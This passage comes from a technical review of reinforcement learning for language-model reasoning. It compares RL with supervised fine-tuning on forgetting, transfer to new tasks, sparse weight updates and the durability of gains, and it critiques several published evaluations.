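The first two rows are the fairest comparison, and in them ReasonMaxxer comes within about a point of the best alternative. The $200 and $6,300 costs are estimates based on published settings.

The other rows have problems with the baselines. DeepSeek's distilled model scored 43.6% on MATH-500 here, compared with 83% to 85% in other evaluations. The prompt was for "a concise solution", which doesn't suit a model that reasons at length. ReasonMaxxer raised the score to 66.2%, still well below the unmodified model's scores in the other evaluations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 37.4% on the same test, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%, so most of its rise to 67.4% may be recovery from a bad prompt. The trained Qwen3-4B model scored 74.6% on MATH-500 but only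 5.0% on AMC23, below its own base model, which suggests a fault in the evaluation.

The method samples answers, checks them and weights them by GRPO's advantage. This makes it close to a single large reinforcement learning update on a fixed set of answers, although Akgül and colleagues describe it as free of reinforcement learning. It omits the repeated sampling that accounts for most of reinforcement learning's cost. About half of the gain depends on penalizing wrong answers. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B only on correct answers raised its MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while the full method raised it to 50.2%.

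For base models, a few dollars seems to buy much of what a short run achieves. The comparison doesn't extend to runs as long as the one in *JustRL*, where the gain on AIME 2025 is much harder to explain by prompts or format.

### Looking inside the model

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes in the internal activations of OLMo-2-1B across 13 public checkpoints, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of its reinforcement learning. They planted mistakes in correct GSM8K solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number in an early step, and trained a simple classifier to detect the mistakes from the activations.

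The classifier did about equally well at every checkpoint. When the error was an added 3, it scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer token, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model produces its answer but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

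This modestly supports the view that training selects abilities the model already has. The first checkpoint came after 200 steps of training, so the study can't show what changed at the start, when improvement is often fastest. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points after that, which leaves little internal change to find. A model could also learn new ways to solve problems without getting better at spotting planted errors.

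Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% after training, which Bangera and Gupta take as proof that the model already had the knowledge. Yue and colleagues' reasoning would instead treat a rise as a sign of new ability. The difference is only three of the 128 test problems, which is too small to support either interpretation.

### A small model with weak pre-training

The two views lead to different choices for a model that saw little mathematics in pre-training and fails nearly all its training problems. If training only selects abilities the model already has, reinforcement learning will fix the format of its answers, raise its accuracy on the few problems it sometimes solves, and then bring no further gains. The money would be better spent on distillation or more pre-training. If training improves individual steps that can combine into new solutions, the model can go further, as long as it trains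 first on short problems that it sometimes gets right. Under either view, we should not expect progress where the model never gets a step right.

Evidence from real mathematics is limited. Mistral-7B, an older model with little mathematical training, averaged 5.6% before reinforcement learning and 5.5% after it on the six tests used by Akgül and colleagues. This is only weak support for selection, because ReasonMaxxer raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 19.9% to 31.7%, so the model had ability that the $600 run did not bring out. The model also scored only 7% on GSM8K, which is much easier than MATH-500, so correct answers were probably being marked wrong.

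A developer can find out which case applies before training by splitting long problems into steps with Wang and colleagues' method and giving the model each step as a separate question. If the model fails a problem but often solves its steps, reinforcement learning on short problems can build on that ability. If it fails one of the steps every time, it first needs worked solutions for that step.

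## Whether the gains last and carry over

A model that scores higher in mathematics or coding after reinforcement learning may have lost some of its old abilities. The gain may also not extend to problems unlike those in the training set, and later training may undo it. Researchers have studied the loss of old abilities most closely, usually by comparing reinforcement learning with SFT.

### Damage to old abilities

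In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how much their accuracy fell on other tasks. The training tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers also tested the models on MATH and two sets of safety questions.

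They compared three methods. Ordinary SFT used answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Self-SFT used correct answers that the model being trained had written beforehand. GRPO used fresh rollouts at every step. The table shows the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two smallest models. A negative number is a gain.

| Model and method | Trained on instruction following | Trained on general knowledge | Trained on Countdown |
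|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

GRPO forgot less than SFT, even on a task where it learned more. On Countdown, GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 60.4 points, compared with 25.5 for SFT, and only SFT reduced performance on other tasks. On instruction following, SFT gained more (25.2 points against 18.4) but lost 27.8 points on other tasks, compared with 3.4 for GRPO.

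Some of this forgetting may be a change in how the model responds more than a loss of knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, the same Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that had only lost some knowledge should still win occasionally, so it was probably responding to ordinary requests as if they were puzzles. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored lost abilities.

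Because SFT might forget less with better settings, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes. They then compared the best trade-offs that each method achieved between a new task (mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use) and six older tests. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores barely moved with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave no better trade-off.

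### Why a model's own answers might protect it

A problem usually has many acceptable answers, which differ in wording or method. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give the ones it already writes, while SFT trains it to imitate the teacher's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning therefore keeps the model closer to its starting checkpoint than SFT does, and that staying close prevents forgetting.

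Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability for answer $y$, and $p(S)$ its total probability for all correct answers, which is its solve rate. Of all the distributions that produce only correct answers, the closest to the model keeps those answers in their existing proportions:

$$
q(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(S)}\ \text{ for correct } y,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\log p(S).
$$

Suppose a model writes correct answer A half the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The closest model that is always right writes A 83% of the time and B 17%, at a distance of −log 0.6, or 0.5. If the teacher always writes B, SFT pushes the model toward writing only B, which is also always right but is much farther away, at −log 0.1, or 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends at the closest always-right model under idealized conditions, which real neural networks don't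 fully meet.

One experiment tested whether distance predicts forgetting by training a small image network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the label for an even image. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting was measured as the loss of that ability. With either training method, forgetting depended almost entirely on the KL divergence between the network before and after training, measured on the new task ($R^2=0.96$). The relationship was weaker for language models ($R^2=0.71$). SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the correct distribution closest to the original model's. The protection therefore seems to depend on which distribution the model learns, and SFT can teach the same one if it has the right answers to copy.

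Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general knowledge, ordinary SFT moved it further than self-SFT did but caused less forgetting.

Both groups also tried to rule out other explanations. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward without comparing answers. Models trained with it learned less than with GRPO but forgot almost as little. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's fresh correct answers worked much like GRPO, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like SFT. These results suggest that models forget less with GRPO than with SFT because they train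 on their own fresh answers.

The answers may not have to come from the very latest version of the model. Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data and used those for SFT. The trained model did as well on the new task as one trained with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. This method needs much less coordination between sampling and training than reinforcement learning does.

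Their explanation also implies that a task very unlike anything the model can do may cause forgetting under either method. They simulated a model as two bell curves, one for its old abilities and one for the new task. Training with an objective like that of reinforcement learning moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged, but when the target was far away, the first curve was disturbed too.

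### The learning rate matters more in distillation

SFT and reinforcement learning differ in their feedback, their objective and the source of the training answers. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) used distillation to separate some of these factors. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, each learned from a 7- or 8-billion-parameter teacher of the same family. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown.

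They independently varied the learning rate, the direction of the KL divergence, and whether the student or the teacher generated the answers. Forward KL gives most weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, and reverse KL to tokens to which the student does. The table shows the results for the Llama student. Each range covers both sources of answers and both KL directions.

| | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
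|---|---|---|
| Average change on seven other tests | at most 1.3 points | a loss of 11.2 to 14.0 points |
| Share of weights that barely changed | 85% to 90% | 52% to 60% |

The learning rate had a far larger effect on forgetting than the source of the answers. In a finer comparison on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's answers forgot slightly less at almost every learning rate, the opposite of what the earlier studies would suggest. The lower rate also didn't reduce accuracy on the new tasks when the objective was forward KL, with accuracy between 71% and 73% in every set-up. With reverse KL, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72%.

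Training students on their own answers with reverse KL did preserve one habit, the language they reasoned in. When the researchers told the teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained this way.

This experiment tests distillation, and its results may not apply to reinforcement learning. A teacher scored every token in every run, and there was no verifier. All the students were trained to match the same teacher, so they were moving toward a similar end point whoever wrote the answers. If distance from the starting checkpoint determines forgetting, students with similar end points should forget similar amounts. In reinforcement learning, any correct answer earns the reward, so the model's own samples help determine where it ends up. The Cambridge result therefore weakens the claim that training on a model's own answers always protects it from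 forgetting, but doesn't explain away the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT.

The learning rate alone probably can't explain that advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues tried SFT at rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, and reinforcement learning still had the better trade-off. Chen and colleagues used only 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their two larger models, which still lost 5.6 to 38.5 points after SFT. But they used 10⁻⁴ for the two smallest models, twice the higher rate in the Cambridge study, so the SFT losses in the first table may be larger than a careful developer would see. A lower rate reduced forgetting in self-SFT, but the model didn't reach the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data.

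These results suggest that a typical RLVR run does little damage. *JustRL* used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower rate in the Cambridge study. But it trained for more than 4,000 steps, compared with 150 in the Cambridge study, and reported only mathematics scores. Developers still need to test a model on other tasks to find out what abilities it lost during a long run.

### Few weights seem to change

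Models might also forget less after reinforcement learning because it changes fewer weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves some weights unchanged even when training can adjust all of them.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to 16-bit rounding, which discards very small updates. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed equally well but no longer had unchanged weights. The Cambridge results fit this explanation, because far more weights stayed unchanged at the lower learning rate, regardless of who wrote the answers. The sparse updates are therefore better evidence that each change is small than that reinforcement learning works on a special part of the model.

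### New versions of the same task

A model can keep its old abilities after training and still learn a skill that works only on familiar problems. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules or images changed after training. Skills learned through reinforcement learning carried over to the changed tasks, while models trained with SFT struggled. But the models needed SFT first, because without it their output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap in models that handle images and text by filtering the SFT data.

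Even in distillation, the source of the answers seems to affect how well the gains carry over. Piskorz and colleagues trained student models on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested them on harder ones with four. Students trained on their own answers scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on the teacher's, with either direction of KL divergence.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well gains in arithmetic carry over to unseen problems. They used the OLMo 2 model family, whose public training data let them check what the models had seen. The data included GSM8K's training problems but not its test problems. They also used GSM1K, a newer set in the same style, and GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The table shows how many points higher the reinforcement-trained models scored than the SFT versions, with one attempt per problem.

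| Model size | GSM8K training problems (seen) | GSM8K test problems | GSM1K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | +58.7 | +56.5 | +48.3 | +50.0 |
| 13 billion | +15.0 | +16.1 | +16.9 | +17.0 |
| 32 billion | +10.2 | +12.1 | +12.7 | +16.2 |

The gains are about as large on unseen problems as on seen ones, so memorizing the training problems can't explain most of the improvement. This is good evidence of transfer, but only to problems that closely resemble the training set.

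Ye and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that reinforcement learning builds genuine reasoning ability in the smallest model and mostly improves sampling efficiency in the largest. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model solved only 17.8% of the GSM8K test problems on one attempt, but 69.1% within eight. Extra attempts would have helped much less if the failures came from hard problems. The model could apparently solve most of the problems but often failed to give an answer that the grader accepted, so part of its gain of more than 50 points probably reflects better formatting or reliability. The study also compares finished releases, so other differences between them may contribute.

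### From mathematics to other subjects

The same OLMo models show almost no gain in programming. With one attempt per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% on HumanEval after reinforcement learning, compared with 42.0% for the SFT version, and 27.1% on MBPP, compared with 28.3%. The larger models scored within about two points of their SFT versions, some higher and some lower. Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward suited mathematics better than code, but they don't say whether the training rewarded code at all. If it didn't, the result means that a large gain in arithmetic didn't carry over to programming and did it little harm.

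By contrast, the mathematics stage of AceReason-Nemotron's training improved its contest programming. How well the gains carry over probably depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Contest problems often depend on mathematical ideas, whereas HumanEval and MBPP mostly require short, routine functions.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It takes more than 20 open models that score well in mathematics and compares them on science questions, coding, planning, logic, conversation and instruction following. Only some carried their improvement over to other subjects. Shenfeld and colleagues cite it as evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning transfer better than those trained by SFT. Public models also differ in their data and starting checkpoints, so this comparison can't establish the cause as firmly as a controlled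 experiment could.

### Reasoning and knowledge

VibeThinker-3B has an unusually large gap between its mathematics and knowledge scores. The table compares the model with others in the report by Xu and colleagues. GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, requires both reasoning and knowledge of the subject.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 70.2% |
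| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-4 | 12 billion | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 91.7% | 91.9% |

VibeThinker-3B matches DeepSeek V3.2 in mathematics but trails it by 12 points in science. Extra computation per problem raised its science score only to 72.9%.

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning on checkable problems relies on a limited set of reusable skills, such as searching for solutions, tracking constraints and correcting errors, and that these skills fit into a small model. Knowledge consists of a vast number of separate facts and concepts, so it needs more parameters. On this view, reinforcement learning can bring a small model close to the largest ones in mathematics but can't make up for facts the model never stored.

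Ye and colleagues provide some independent support. They tested OLMo 2 on multiple-choice questions about topics that were common in its training data and topics that appeared only once. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2% on common topics and from 53.6% to 68.2% on rare ones. The larger gain on rare topics is consistent with the hypothesis.

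VibeThinker-3B is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because its training also differs from that of the other models. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger, yet it scores 6 points higher in science and 10 points lower in mathematics. Much of the gap could therefore come from VibeThinker-3B's focus on mathematics and code. A better test would apply the same training to models of several sizes. Xu and colleagues also don't report a GPQA-Diamond score from before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell whether that training raised or lowered the model's science performance.

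VibeThinker-3B doesn't show the same gap in instruction following. It scores 93.4% on IFEval, the instruction-following test that Chen and colleagues used. But its last training stage rewarded this skill, so the score doesn't show that the model retained it through the mathematics training. Strong performance in mathematics doesn't guarantee good instruction following. OpenReasoning-Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model in the same comparison, scores 80.2% on AIME 2026 but 44.0% on IFEval.

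### After the next round of training

A developer who has trained a model to reason may later want to teach it new facts. Thinking Machines tried this with Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions and reason, partly with reinforcement learning. To build an assistant that knew its internal documents, the company fine-tuned the model on them and tracked how well it answered questions about them and how well it followed instructions on IFEval.

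| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone cut the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, almost in half. Mixing in chat data with answers that Qwen3-8B itself had written prevented most of the drop, but the model then knew less about the documents. No mixture kept the original score. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its old behavior.

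The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for on-policy distillation, with general chat requests unrelated to the documents as prompts. This brought the IFEval score back to within 2 points of its old level. The score on the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%, perhaps because the model had become better at answering questions in general.

Training a model on a fixed set of its own answers can still degrade its behavior. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers it had just written, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. The company attributes this to the slight difference between any finite batch and the model's true distribution. The first update therefore changes the model a little, and the saved answers no longer come from the current model. Self-SFT caused forgetting in the same way in experiments by Chen and colleagues. On-policy distillation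 avoids the problem because the student keeps writing new answers while the teacher stays the same.

Thinking Machines suggests that behavior learned through reinforcement learning is fragile because it depends on a small part of the network. That explanation is doubtful if the sparse updates are mostly an effect of rounding. The experiment also doesn't test behavior learned in another way, so it shows that later training can erode behavior learned through reinforcement learning, but not that such behavior is especially fragile.

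Gains in mathematics can disappear too, although the assistant experiment didn't measure them. The *JustRL* model lost all of its gains when Li, Zuo and colleagues trained it to imitate a teacher that hadn't had similar training. Later reinforcement learning on a different subject seems safer, since AceReason-Nemotron's coding stage barely changed its AIME scores.

An advantage can also vanish because other models catch up. Piskorz and colleagues trained their Countdown student models with RLVR for 300 steps on four-number puzzles, and found that the best checkpoint before reinforcement learning was not the best one to train further. Some students that had learned from the teacher's answers started near 0% and ended with the highest scores, while the scores of some that had started well collapsed later in the run.

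If later training removes a gain, restoring it can take much less training than producing it did. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the original run. A developer who plans more training therefore has good reason to keep the checkpoint from the end of reinforcement learning, since it can serve as the teacher later.

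Compression raises a similar concern, because users often store a small model's weights in eight or four bits to fit it on a laptop or phone. The changes made by reinforcement learning can be smaller than the gap between neighboring 16-bit values, and the gaps in a four-bit format are much wider. Some of the gain may still survive, since many small changes in a consistent direction can push some weights to a new value. None of the experiments above tested a model that was compressed after training. The closest are Tran and Yu's runs with eight-bit weights, but there the learned changes were in a separate adapter. A developer would have to compress both the starting checkpoint and the trained model and compare their scores to find out how much of the gain survives.
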